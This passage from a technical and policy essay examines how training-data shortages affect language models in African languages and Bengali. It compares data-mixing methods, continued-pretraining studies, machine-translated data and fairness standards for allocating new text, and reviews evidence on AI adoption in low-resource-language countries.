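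| Text available | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3.33 | UniMax, at most 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 272 units (0.27 passes) | 184 units (0.18 passes) | 148 units (0.15 passes) |
| 100 | 27 units (0.27 passes) | 92 units (0.92 passes) | 148 units (1.48 passes) |
| 1 | 0.27 units (0.27 passes) | 23 units (23 passes) | 4 units (4 passes) |

UniMax reduces the amount of text from both the largest and the smallest language, and the language in the middle gains. The same happens in the updated mC4 corpus with a budget of about a trillion tokens and a limit of one pass through each language's text. The model trains on roughly 500 times as much English as Yoruba, compared with 24 times as much at a temperature of 3.33. Swahili's share drops from 0.51% to 0.09%, while Chinese rises from 2.2% to 3.2%.

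### Overfitting on repeated text

The argument for giving the smallest languages a smaller share of the training mixture is that too much repetition makes a model overfit, or memorize its training text, as some of the Goldfish models did. Sampling a trillion tokens from the original mC4 at a temperature of 3.33 would repeat the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

Chung and colleagues trained models with 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters on each of three mixtures and tracked their loss on held-out English and Yoruba. At a temperature of 1, the loss was much higher in Yoruba than in English, and making the model larger did little to close the gap. At 3.33, the smallest model showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the middle one showed a little, and the largest overfitted conspicuously. When they trained the smallest model for longer, it also began to overfit, after about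 300,000 steps. A short test on a small model would therefore have missed the problem.

Repeating text in one language may also harm the model's performance in others. Chung and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Danny Hernandez and colleagues that repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times can do as much harm as halving the size of the model. The saturation formula in *ATLAS* does not account for this harm, since under that formula another pass over the data never makes the model worse.

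With UniMax, the gap between English and Yoruba closed and no overfitting appeared. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because each mixture had its own tokenizer, so losses are not comparable between mixtures. The gap could also have closed partly because English fell from nearly half of the training text to about 1%.

Scores on TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages, are easier to compare. The averages here are recalculated from the scores for each language because some of the printed averages don't match those scores.

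| Parameters | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3.33 | UniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 80.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 3.7 billion | 82.0 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| 13 billion | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

UniMax beats the higher temperature by about half a point at every model size. Moving away from natural proportions has a larger effect. In the smallest model, this rebalancing raised Swahili from 80.0 to 85.6 and Bengali from 79.4 to 86.5 without any new text, while English fell less, from 78.7 to 76.5. In the largest model, Swahili gained only 1.4 points.

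TyDi QA doesn't include Yoruba or any other language from the bottom of the corpus, where repetition is heaviest. The smallest language it covers is Swahili, which ranked 62nd of 107. UniMax also did better on a translation test at all three sizes. When Chung and colleagues varied the limit on passes, the scores were 82.2 with one pass, 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten, so the limit made little difference to these languages.

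Later work has mostly kept a limit without showing that it matters much. In *Lugha-Llama*, Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on another 5 billion tokens of mainly African text, once with UniMax and once in natural proportions. It scored 26.05% and 26.00% respectively on the AfriMMLU exam questions. Guessing gives 25%, so the model was too weak for the test to show a difference. Temperature sampling is also still in use. *Aura-2B* documents a model for 37 African languages whose builders used it to balance text from FineWeb2. Data Science for Social Impact said in October 2026 that the second part of its AfirkaLLM series would report an experiment on how far to flatten the mixture for its 40 languages.

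### Further training on African text

Continued pretraining means training a finished model further on new text, here in languages that were scarce in its original training data. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes an early example, AfroXLMR, which is an existing multilingual model adapted to 17 African languages. The original model had not been trained on nine of them.

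Buzaaba and colleagues did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, 92% of them English. They added 10 billion tokens from WURA, a cleaned collection of text in 16 African languages plus English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. In two other versions, they replaced 40% of that text with English, using educational web pages in one and pages about mathematics in the other. The table shows average scores across the tested languages that were in the training text. There are 11 for the three IrokoBench tests and 6 for AfriQA, a test of factual questions.

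| Added text | Exam questions | Maths problems | Sentence pairs | AfriQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 4.7 | 35.0 | 24.5 |
| WURA only | 35.4 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 45.6 |
| WURA and educational English | 36.6 | 5.6 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| WURA and English mathematics | 35.3 | 6.7 | 40.2 | 49.9 |

The gain on AfriQA is large, but scores on the other tests started near chance and rose only slightly. Replacing African text with English didn't hurt the exam scores and may have helped them, which suggests that the model lacked knowledge as well as vocabulary.

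The largest study of this kind is *AfriqueLLM*, from a team at McGill University and Microsoft. The team pooled text in 20 African languages from FineWeb2, WURA and MADLAD-400, then added English, French, Portuguese, Arabic, code, mathematics and some machine-translated text. They trained several open models on this mixture, which totaled about 25 billion tokens. The scores for African languages are averages over seven tests.

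| Base model | African languages, before | After | English, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

The adapted Qwen 3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than the unadapted Gemma 3 27B (60.7), a model nearly twice its size. The adaptation took 31 hours on 64 graphics processors. That is a small expense for a university or a government, so computing is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

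Qwen gained much more than Gemma, and the reason is open to interpretation. The team credits Qwen's strong general ability, which the new text allowed it to use in African languages. Qwen 3 14B's maths score rose from 16.6% to 45.0%, which fits that explanation. But Gemma was already fairly good in these languages and had less room to improve. About three-quarters of Gemma 3 12B's improvement was in translation, where its score rose from 44.1 to 65.0. Its average on the other six tests rose by about one point.

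The results for single languages also fit this. Further training raised Gemma 3 12B from 43.6 to 54.6 in Yoruba and from 41.4 to 54.5 in Oromo, but left Swahili almost unchanged (66.8 before, 66.3 after). Much of the added text comes from public web pages that Google could also have used, so for Swahili the model may have been trained on the same pages again. In that sense, continued pretraining is often another way of rebalancing, with a smaller share of English and a larger share of African languages at the end of training.

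The pool contains 258 million Yoruba tokens, and the team's figures imply that the model trained on them four times. It may have trained on some pages more often, because this pool, like the Pretoria lab's, could contain the same page from more than one source.

### Losses in English and in languages left out

Every *AfriqueLLM* model in the table except Qwen 3 8B got worse at English, and all five got worse at French, although the training text included about a billion tokens of each language. Llama declined the most, by 11% in English and 9% in French. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, where training on new text overwrites some of what the model had learned from earlier text.

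Buzaaba and colleagues' WURA-only model improved from 61.4% to 65.4% on the English exam questions but fell from 16.0% to 11.2% on the English maths problems. That drop is 12 questions out of 250, so it could be partly chance. The version with extra mathematics lost almost nothing.

Training on African text can weaken a model's reasoning in African languages as well. When *AfriqueLLM* trained Gemma 3 12B on web text without code or mathematics, the model's translation score rose by 13 points, but its score on African exam questions fell from 48.2% to 46.7% and its maths score from 24.1% to 23.8%. Adding code, mathematics and translated text to the mixture raised the maths score to 30.9%. Google's chat version of the same model scores 36.5%, so a developer who wants a good maths tutor in Hausa would still have to train the adapted model to follow instructions.

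Languages missing from the added text did not improve on average. In *Lugha-Llama*, the average exam score for Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof was 28.8% before training on WURA and 28.2% after. On AfriQA, the average for Bemba, Fon and Twi was 11.3 both before and after.

*AfriqueLLM* then trained a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on the 20 languages, with extra code and mathematics. It trained the model again with 30 more African languages in the mixture and compared the two versions. The tests cover five of the added languages, the same five that *Lugha-Llama* left out.

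| Test | Original model | Trained on 20 languages | Trained on 50 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 32.4 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| Maths problems | 8.3 | 8.1 | 21.1 |
| Sentence pairs | 34.3 | 33.7 | 36.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 36.9 | 36.8 | 51.6 |
| Translation | 22.2 | 24.1 | 56.3 |
| What a user is asking for | 33.3 | 32.4 | 61.4 |
| Topic of a text | 59.0 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 32.3 | 32.0 | 48.6 |

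A small amount of text in these five languages raised their average score by 16.6 points, after billions of tokens in related languages had not helped. The scores for the original 20 languages stayed at 58.3. Because the two versions differ only in the 30 added languages, this comparison is much better evidence that missing text causes poor quality than any ranking of languages by their number of web pages. It is also evidence against the idea that a model, at least one of this size, will learn Wolof or Ewe from related languages.

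The exam scores rose by only 5 points, about as much as the 20 larger languages gained from their own text. This result doesn't support the guess that a little more Wolof text would raise exam scores especially well, though a much larger model with more knowledge could behave differently.

### Training from scratch

Continued pretraining normally keeps the model's old tokenizer, a disadvantage that more text can't fix. Qwen 3's tokenizer splits Amharic words into about five times as many pieces as English ones, so an adapted Qwen with the same tokenizer is as slow and expensive to use in Amharic as the original. Developers who train a model from scratch can design its vocabulary around African languages.

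Vambo AI, a South African start-up, did this with MORENA, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters for 12 African languages, English and French. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), co-founder Isheanesu Misi said MORENA beats a Google model eight times its size at modelling African text. The article doesn't give the amount of training text or any scores. If "modelling" means predicting held-out text, MORENA may be no better at answering questions than the Goldfish models were. Vambo AI recommends further training for each use, which would make sense for a model of that kind.

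*KW5-Lite* documents a smaller model for Swahili, with 110 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens with a single graphics processor. Nobody has found nearly that much text for most African languages, so adapting an existing multilingual model remains the better choice for them.

### The African Languages Lab

*The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) reports a collection of 19 billion tokens and 12,628 hours of speech in 40 languages, and average gains of 23.7 points in translation. The gains came from training Llama 3.2 1B on sentences paired with their translations. The team did not pretrain the model on the 19 billion tokens.

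The average chrF++ score over 31 languages rose from 8.1 to 31.8. Part of that gain probably came from following instructions better. Correcting the original model's output would have taken an average of more than six edits per word of the reference translation. A rate that high usually means that a model kept writing long after it should have stopped, and teaching it to stop would raise its score in any language.

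The trained model still beat Google Translate in 6 of the 22 languages that both cover, including Yoruba (30.9 against 21.1) and Twi (46.8 against 31.5). Its average over all 22 was lower, at 36.4 against 44.1. Training slightly lowered its score in Fon, from 10.6 to 9.5.

The collection needs checking before anyone relies on its size. It has 2.4 billion tokens of Yoruba, nine times as many as the *AfriqueLLM* team found in three of the best-known sources, and different tokenizers can't explain a difference that large. One of its sources is CCAligned, which did badly in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit. Wang and colleagues filter mainly by comparing the lengths of paired sentences, and for 73% of the languages, no native speaker has checked the result.

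They also link the amount of text to translation quality, reporting an average score of 45.7 for languages with more than a billion tokens and 24.3 for those with fewer than 100 million. The scores in their table average 38.2 and 23.9. The group with more text still has the higher average, but Swahili, with 0.7 billion tokens, has the best score (72.3), and Amharic, with the most text, scores 28.7.

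### Machine-translated text

A builder can machine-translate as much good English text into Swahili as the budget allows. The builder can also choose better articles and a better translator than those behind the web translations Thompson and colleagues studied, so their findings don't necessarily mean this is a bad idea.

Buzaaba and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o translate 130 million tokens of educational English pages, which came to 190 million tokens in Swahili. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on four mixtures of a billion tokens each, so the last column is also the gain per billion tokens.

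| Added text | Score on Swahili exam questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | |
| Swahili web text | 41.0 | 6.4 |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% educational English | 42.6 | 8.0 |
| 60% Swahili web text, 40% educational text translated into Swahili | 46.0 | 11.4 |
| Translated educational text only | 43.8 | 9.2 |

Training on the translated text gave better results than training on text that people had written in Swahili, even though there was so little translated text that the last model must have been trained on it about five times over. Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that a page's topic matters more than its language, and that Swahili web text is poorer than the best English text. Both conclusions are plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, and the only test is an exam, for which educational pages are unusually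 good preparation. Nobody checked whether the model's Swahili had become stiffer or more like English, which is the most obvious risk.

The *AfriqueLLM* experiments found a smaller effect. The team used GPT-4.1 to translate web pages on ten subjects and worked maths problems into 17 African languages, producing 324 million tokens in total. Adding these translations to web text, code and mathematics raised Gemma 3 4B's translation score from 62.3 to 63.2 and changed its other scores by no more than 0.3 points. The improvement was therefore confined to translation in this comparison, where only the translated text changed, although the paper attributes consistent improvements to such text.

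The same study compared the GPT-4.1 text with noisier material, the best 4 million (456 million tokens) of a billion sentence pairs from an earlier Meta translation project. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these pairs improved translation about as much as the smaller GPT-4.1 set. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 30.9% on maths with the GPT-4.1 text, 27.8% with the filtered pairs and 29.6% with both. The researchers suspect that larger models are more sensitive to noise, which would also fit Chung and colleagues' finding that larger models overfit first.

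Adelani had reached a similar view of text quality using a much simpler kind of model. He tested published Yoruba and Twi word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. They captured similarities in meaning poorly because the text they were trained on was either scarce or bad, so he trained new ones on carefully chosen text.

### What a token is worth

Two teams gave further training to the same Llama model, and their results give a rough estimate of how quickly the benefit shrinks as text is added. On the *AfriqueLLM* tests, the WURA-only Lugha-Llama averaged 45.9 after 10 billion tokens, a gain of 10.6 points. The *AfriqueLLM* version gained 14.1 points from about 25 billion. Treating the two runs as one curve, the gain was about a point per billion tokens for the first 10 billion and less than a quarter of a point per billion for the next 15 billion.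 This is only an indication, because the two mixtures differ in quality and in the languages they cover, and Lugha-Llama was still ahead on three of the seven tests.

The drop is clearer when languages are compared. The 20 larger languages in *AfriqueLLM* average about 930 million training tokens each, including repeats. Training on them raised Qwen 3 4B's score by 23 points, from 31.5 to 54.9. The five small languages in the later experiment have about 115 million tokens each, also including repeats, and gained nearly 17 points from almost the same starting score. An eighth of the text therefore brought about 70% of the gain. The two experiments used different base models and languages, but the result is what a scaling law with diminishing returns would predict.

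Before repetition, those five languages average only 23 million tokens each. A funder who wants the largest improvement per token should therefore start with languages that have almost no text, rather than with Swahili or Hausa.

General text can even beat specialized text. *AfriqueLLM* compared its adapted Llama with a version that another group had trained on 4,060 translated health documents. When translating health documents from English into five African languages, the general version scored 58.5 and the specialized one 47.8. When translating into English, the specialized version scored higher, 68.0 to 57.3. Writing a language seems to depend more than reading it on training with a lot of text in that language.

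### New collection, and speech

CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* partly credits recent progress to a few collection efforts, including Mozilla's Common Voice, the Lacuna Fund, African Next Voices and the Masakhane AI Hub. The newest large programme is LINGUA Africa. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the programme's 26 projects serve health, farming and justice, and cover languages, dialects and sign languages with more than 500 million speakers. *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a narrower World Bank plan, supported by the Gates Foundation, to bring Chichewa into AI models. Chichewa isn't among the worst-supplied languages, since the *AfriqueLLM* pool has 230 million tokens of it, nearly as many as of Yoruba.

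Much of the data being collected, including Common Voice and African Next Voices, is speech. Recordings help software understand people who talk to it, which may be what a farmer who doesn't write Luganda needs most. They add to a text corpus only if somebody transcribes them and the words are new. Common Voice volunteers mostly read existing sentences aloud, so a thousand hours of their recordings may add no new text. Sign languages have no widely used written form, and data for them is video.

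In the collection that Wang and colleagues describe, the languages with the most recorded speech are not the ones with the most text. Kinyarwanda has 3,839 hours of speech and Luganda has 1,728, while Amharic, which has the most text, has 238. Ten of the 40 languages have no recordings.

At 100 words a minute, Luganda's 1,728 hours of recordings would come to about 10 million words, or perhaps 30 million tokens. The *AfriqueLLM* pool has 42 million tokens of Luganda from the web. If the recordings were free conversation, transcribing them all could increase that supply by more than half and add everyday speech, which news sites and Bibles lack. A few thousand hours of transcripts would add a negligible amount to the English supply.

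### Languages with too little text for any of this

The smallest language with a measured gain from continued pretraining is Twi, with 11 million tokens of its own and about as many under the broader label Akan. The *AfriqueLLM* team trained on languages with far less, down to about 256,000 tokens for Kanuri in Latin script, but their tests don't cover these, so nobody knows whether it helped. They left out five altogether:

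| Language | Where people speak it | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Umbundu | Angola | 541,000 |
| Tamasheq, in Tifinagh script | Mali and neighbouring countries | 401,000 |
| Tumbuka | Malawi, Zambia | 229,000 |
| Nuer | South Sudan, Ethiopia | 224,000 |
| Chokwe | Angola and neighbouring countries | 33,000 |

Most languages in the pool that Data Science for Social Impact assembled have fewer than a million tokens each, and many have fewer than 10,000. Five passes through 10,000 tokens gives only 50,000, so rebalancing doesn't help. Machine translation doesn't help much either, because it needs a model that already writes the language well. Buzaaba and colleagues chose Swahili for their test because GPT-4o handles it well. In Fon, which has nearly 7 million tokens in the *AfriqueLLM* pool, GPT-4o often switches to English or refuses to answer.

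The remaining option is to have people produce the text. Ten million tokens, about what Twi had, is around 4 million words at two and a half tokens per word. Someone who writes or transcribes a thousand words of Nuer a day would need 4,000 working days, so 17 or 18 people could do it in a year.

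## What a fair share would be, and for whom

Paying 18 people to write Nuer for a year would cost far less than training a large model. But a funder would first have to decide whether anyone owes Nuer speakers that text, and whether they should come before the 94 million speakers of Hausa. The answers depend on what is unfair about how text is distributed now.

### The unfairness argument

Spelled out, the usual complaint goes like this:

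1. People have an equal claim to good service from widely used systems, whatever language they speak.
2. When a language has little text, its speakers get worse service.
3. The amount of text in a language depends neither on how many people speak it nor on choices that they have made.
4. Speakers of these languages therefore get worse service for reasons that can't justify it, which is unfair.

The first premise is the most open to dispute. A company that sells a chatbot in English doesn't obviously wrong people who speak only Wolof, any more than a Danish newspaper wrongs people who can't read Danish. The claim to equal treatment is much stronger when people can't avoid the system. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, describes how Meta uses a multilingual model to detect harmful posts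 in about 100 languages. People whose posts are wrongly removed didn't choose to use the model. Nicholas and Bhatia also expect that governments could use such models to answer citizens' questions or even to decide on benefits and refugee status. An equal claim on a government office is easy to defend, so the premise is easiest to defend for systems that governments, schools and dominant platforms rely on.

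The second premise is well supported for languages with almost no text, such as Wolof and Ewe, where adding a little text made a model much better. It is less well supported for languages with a few hundred million characters, since GPT-4o's scores in them barely correlated with the amount of text.

The third premise's claim about numbers is clearly true, since Faroese has more text than Yoruba. Its claim about choices is harder to judge. Most posts on r/yoruba are in English, and nobody forces people to write them that way. African governments have also had decades to use more of their countries' languages in schools and courts. Adelani blames the shortage partly on weak language policies and a lack of government support, but also on colonial rule, which suppressed African languages, and on the rulers who kept the colonial ranking of languages after independence. Many speakers came to see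 their own language as inferior, and many languages still lack a spell-checker or a keyboard with the right letters.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question in Yoruba today had almost no say in how little Yoruba text there is. A writer who picks English to reach more readers is making a sensible choice, but no single writer chose the shortage that millions of such choices produce. States had more say in it, so some of the duty to fix the shortage falls on African governments as well as on AI companies.

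### Speakers who also know English, French or Arabic

One objection is that many people with little text in their own language also know a language with plenty, and can use a model in that language. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined which languages people use in practice, based on 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally lower than the share of the population who know English. In Africa and Asia it was higher, and African languages were almost absent.

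The sample includes only people who had at least five conversations, so a farmer who tried Hausa once, got nonsense and gave up isn't in it. Early users were probably also richer and better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that Africans manage in English, though supporters of the objection could take it as proof.

Daepp and Slaughter suspect that people use English because models perform poorly in their other languages. Fifteen models averaged 64.6 on a multilingual exam in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3 in five African languages. People rarely used a language other than English unless the models' average score in it was about 65 or more. That fits their suspicion, but the languages with high scores also tend to belong to rich countries, and the study can't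 separate the effect of quality from that of wealth. Homework could be another reason. Schooling was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries, and it was most common in the poorest ones. A Nigerian student with an exam in English has good reason to ask in English, even if the model is good at Yoruba.

Even people who know English may be worse off using it. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites an experiment in which 294 university students learned less from material in a foreign language than from the same material in their own. It also cites a study in which students with weaker English learned a programming concept better when taught in Tamil and English than in English alone. The objection therefore weakens bilingual speakers' claim but does not remove it, and it does not apply to people who know only Wolof or Hausa.

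### What a web archive owes anyone

A second objection is that a web crawl records what people have published, so no language is owed a share of it. This is true of the archive itself, just as a library isn't unfair to Wolof speakers if it has few books in Wolof because few have been written.

The objection is much less convincing when applied to what developers do with the archive. They decide how often to repeat each language, how much of it to include in the tokenizer's sample, and whether to pay for more text. The archive isn't a neutral record either, because its contents depend on the addresses where the crawler starts. The objection is enough to reject the demand that a corpus mirror the world's population, but the argument above doesn't depend on that demand, because its premises are about the quality of service. A company that sells a model in Nigeria is responsible for that quality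 however little Yoruba the crawler found.

### Whether transfer makes more text unnecessary

Yoruba may need far less than a proportional share of text if a model can apply in Yoruba what it learned in English. This objection to proportional shares is largely correct. GPT-4o did far better on exams in Yoruba than one would expect from the small supply of Yoruba text. Japanese is an even better example. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the gap between English and Japanese on a standard exam fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o. On a harder exam, GPT-5's scores in the two languages differed by no more than two points, although the web has far less Japanese than English.

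Transfer also has drawbacks that exam scores don't measure. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that models trained mostly on English carry English assumptions into other languages. In their example, a model may link the dove with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, *uso*, can be an insult. They add that such errors are hard to trace because the cause may lie in another language. For the smallest languages, transfer may not happen, as the *AfriqueLLM* results for Wolof and Ewe suggest.

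Speakers have a claim to enough text for a model to work well in their language, which may be far less than a share proportional to their population.

### Standards of fairness applied to four languages

Researchers have proposed several standards for a fair distribution. The simplest is text in proportion to speakers, or a representation ratio of 1. Another is based only on a model's results. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's loss across languages, so a fair model predicts text equally well in all of them.

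In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) complain that researchers usually choose between multilingual models without stating any view of fairness. They favour choosing the model that does best in its worst language, a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig proposed in 2022 to weight quality by demand:

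M = Σ d × u, where d = n^k ÷ (the sum of n^k over all languages)

Here u is model quality in a language as a share of the best possible, n is the language's number of speakers, and d is the weight it gets. Every speaker counts equally when k is 1, and every language counts equally when k is 0, so that a language with a thousand speakers counts as much as Hausa.

Finally, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure inequality in model quality across languages. It is 0 when every language has the same quality and rises towards 1 as the differences grow.

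Four languages show where these standards conflict. The scores are GPT-4o's on the AfriMMLU exam questions. The figure of 10 million Wolof speakers is an assumption, since there is no firm count.

| Language | Speakers | Characters in MADLAD-400 | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 95 million | 2.4 billion | 77.4 |
| Hausa | 94 million | 630 million | 67.2 |
| Yoruba | 53 million | 239 million | 61.2 |
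| Wolof | 10 million | 4.5 million | 37.8 |

Suppose a funder can pay for 300 million characters of good new text, at the same price in every language. That is about 50 million words, or a year's work for about 220 people writing a thousand words a day. Suppose also that each doubling of a language's text raises its score by 4.3 points. This rule fits the four scores to within about a point, but it is only an illustration, and it fails for Ewe, which has seven times as much text as Wolof but a lower score.

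The table shows how many million characters the funder would buy in each language to do as well as possible by each standard.

| Standard | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in proportion to speakers | 0 | 73 | 157 | 70 |
| Average quality, every speaker equal | 0 | 73 | 157 | 70 |
| Average quality, every language equal | 0 | 0 | 33 | 267 |
| Least variance in quality | 0 | 0 | 48 | 252 |
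| Best result for the worst served | 0 | 0 | 60 | 240 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 0 | 0 | 60 | 240 |

If each doubling of a language's text brings the same gain, an extra character helps more the less text the language already has. When that gain is multiplied by the number of speakers, the best place for the next character is always the language with the fewest characters per speaker. A funder who keeps adding text there ends up equalizing characters per speaker, which is why the first two rows are the same. Proportional text is therefore a reasonable goal for someone who wants to help the most people, as long as returns diminish in roughly this way.

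The real disagreement is between standards that count speakers and standards that count languages. The first group gives Hausa and Yoruba more than three-quarters of the money, and the second gives Wolof at least four-fifths. But the choice makes less difference to the results than to the budget:

| | Now | Text in proportion to speakers | Best result for the worst served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof score | 37.8 | 55.2 | 62.6 |
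| Yoruba score | 61.2 | 64.3 | 62.6 |
| Hausa score | 67.2 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| Average over all speakers | 68.6 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.128 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

Putting the worst served first lowers the average speaker's score by 0.3 points and raises the score for Wolof speakers by more than 7. Under every standard, Wolof would receive at least 70 million characters, nearly 16 times what it has now, and Swahili would receive none. A funder could therefore begin with Wolof before deciding which standard is fairest.

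Variance and the Gini coefficient are useful for describing inequality between languages but are bad targets, because a developer can lower both by making the model worse in the better-served languages. A model that scored 37.8 in all four languages would be perfectly equal but useless. Lowering scores in this way doesn't help a developer meet the other standards.

If every language counts equally, nearly all the money could go to languages that few people speak, because the 2,191 languages in the lowest Joshi class average fewer than half a million speakers each. If money is divided by number of speakers instead, a small language can go on indefinitely without receiving any. A company that weights customers by what they can pay would probably fund languages that already have plenty of text.

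None of these standards takes account of people who speak several languages. Rawls was writing about people, and the worst-served person is someone who speaks only Wolof, not a lawyer in Dakar who also reads French. A better measure would rate how well models work for each person in the best-served language they know well, but nobody has reliable figures for how many Wolof speakers know French well enough to use a model in it. The measure would also count costs, because an Amharic user would still pay for several times as many tokens even if models had equal exam scores in every language.

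### AI use where the main language has little text

If poor model quality in a language matters to its speakers, we would expect them to use AI less. Microsoft uses data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product. Its reports compare the Global North with the Global South, broadly the richer and poorer countries. The last row comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September update.

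| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening, as both reports say, but only in percentage points. The ratio has hardly moved, because use is growing at nearly the same rate in both groups. Internet access explains much of the gap. It reaches 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South, so in early 2026 about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI.

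Microsoft has also tried to isolate the effect of language on AI use. Its *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi and Laos as countries where people use AI less than income and internet access would predict. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a more detailed study by Microsoft researchers (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), classified countries by how much web text exists in their dominant language and compared AI use across 147 countries and economies. The share of people using AI was 9.9% where the dominant language was low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere.

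After the researchers adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of 2.1 points remained, less than a fifth of the original. They describe it as a shortfall of about 20%, measured against the actual level of 10.0%. It is 17% of the 12.1% that their model predicts without the language barrier.

The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods tried gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective size of only about 21 countries. The classification is also odd in places. The researchers had GPT-5 pick each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Cameroon, Chad and Benin were classified as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language there, but Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, was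 classified as low-resource.

Mistakes like these would probably make the language effect look smaller than it is, because they put many badly served people in the comparison group. Leaving out literacy could have the opposite effect, since countries where fewer people can read probably have both less text and less AI use. The language effect is most likely modest, and income and infrastructure clearly matter more. Misra and colleagues also say that the only solution is to build better training datasets, but a study of usage can't establish that.

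Growth in AI use in Asia provides some further evidence. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, and Microsoft gives AI models' better Korean and Japanese as one of the main reasons. Other changes in that period included a popular image generator in ChatGPT and new national policies in Japan. Laos was also among the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest, with a rise of 31%, so a low-resource language doesn't rule out rapid growth. No African country was among the 15.

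### Evidence of harm

Low use is a loss only if people would have benefited from using AI more, so direct evidence of harm would strengthen the argument. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023) distinguishes representational harm, which is a false or demeaning picture of a group, from allocational harm, which is a smaller share of something valuable, such as jobs or medical care. The survey found too little documentation of the harms that text-generating systems cause.

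There is little firm evidence that a model has harmed patients, farmers or benefit claimants in Africa by handling their language badly, and this remains a weak point in the case for African languages. The low exam scores make such failures likely, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. Failures may also go unrecorded, because a farmer who gets a useless answer in Luganda will probably stop asking rather than report it.

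The harm is best documented in content moderation. Nicholas and Bhatia note that online platforms have been criticized for not doing more about posts that incited violence in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Myanmar. A shortage of text does not fully explain this, since companies also decide how many moderators to hire who can read Amharic or Burmese. But weak software makes a shortage of moderators more dangerous. Nicholas and Bhatia recommend that language models never make decisions about immigration or health care without human oversight, which matters most in languages where nobody has tested the models properly.

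### Bengali and the question of whether Africa is a special case

Bengali is a good test of whether the problem is limited to Africa. It has about 285 million speakers, a long literary tradition and official status in Bangladesh. Roy and Roy blame its shortage of text on decades of funding, research and design decisions that put English first, and argue that neither a small population nor a lack of writing can explain it.

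They report that Bengali has less than 0.5% of web content and "nearly 4%" of the world's people, but the 242 million native speakers they count are only 3%. That still leaves Bengali with at most a sixth of its proportional share. They also report 67 English tokens for every Bengali one. This ratio compares 2 trillion tokens in an English collection with 30 billion Bengali tokens in Sangraha, a separate collection for Indian languages, so it depends on which two collections they picked. They say it shows only the order of magnitude.

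Bengali has about 105 tokens per speaker in Sangraha, while Yoruba has about 5 in the *AfriqueLLM* pool. The tokenizers and collections differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than twentyfold. The older models Anthropic tested also came much closer to their English scores in Bengali than in Yoruba.

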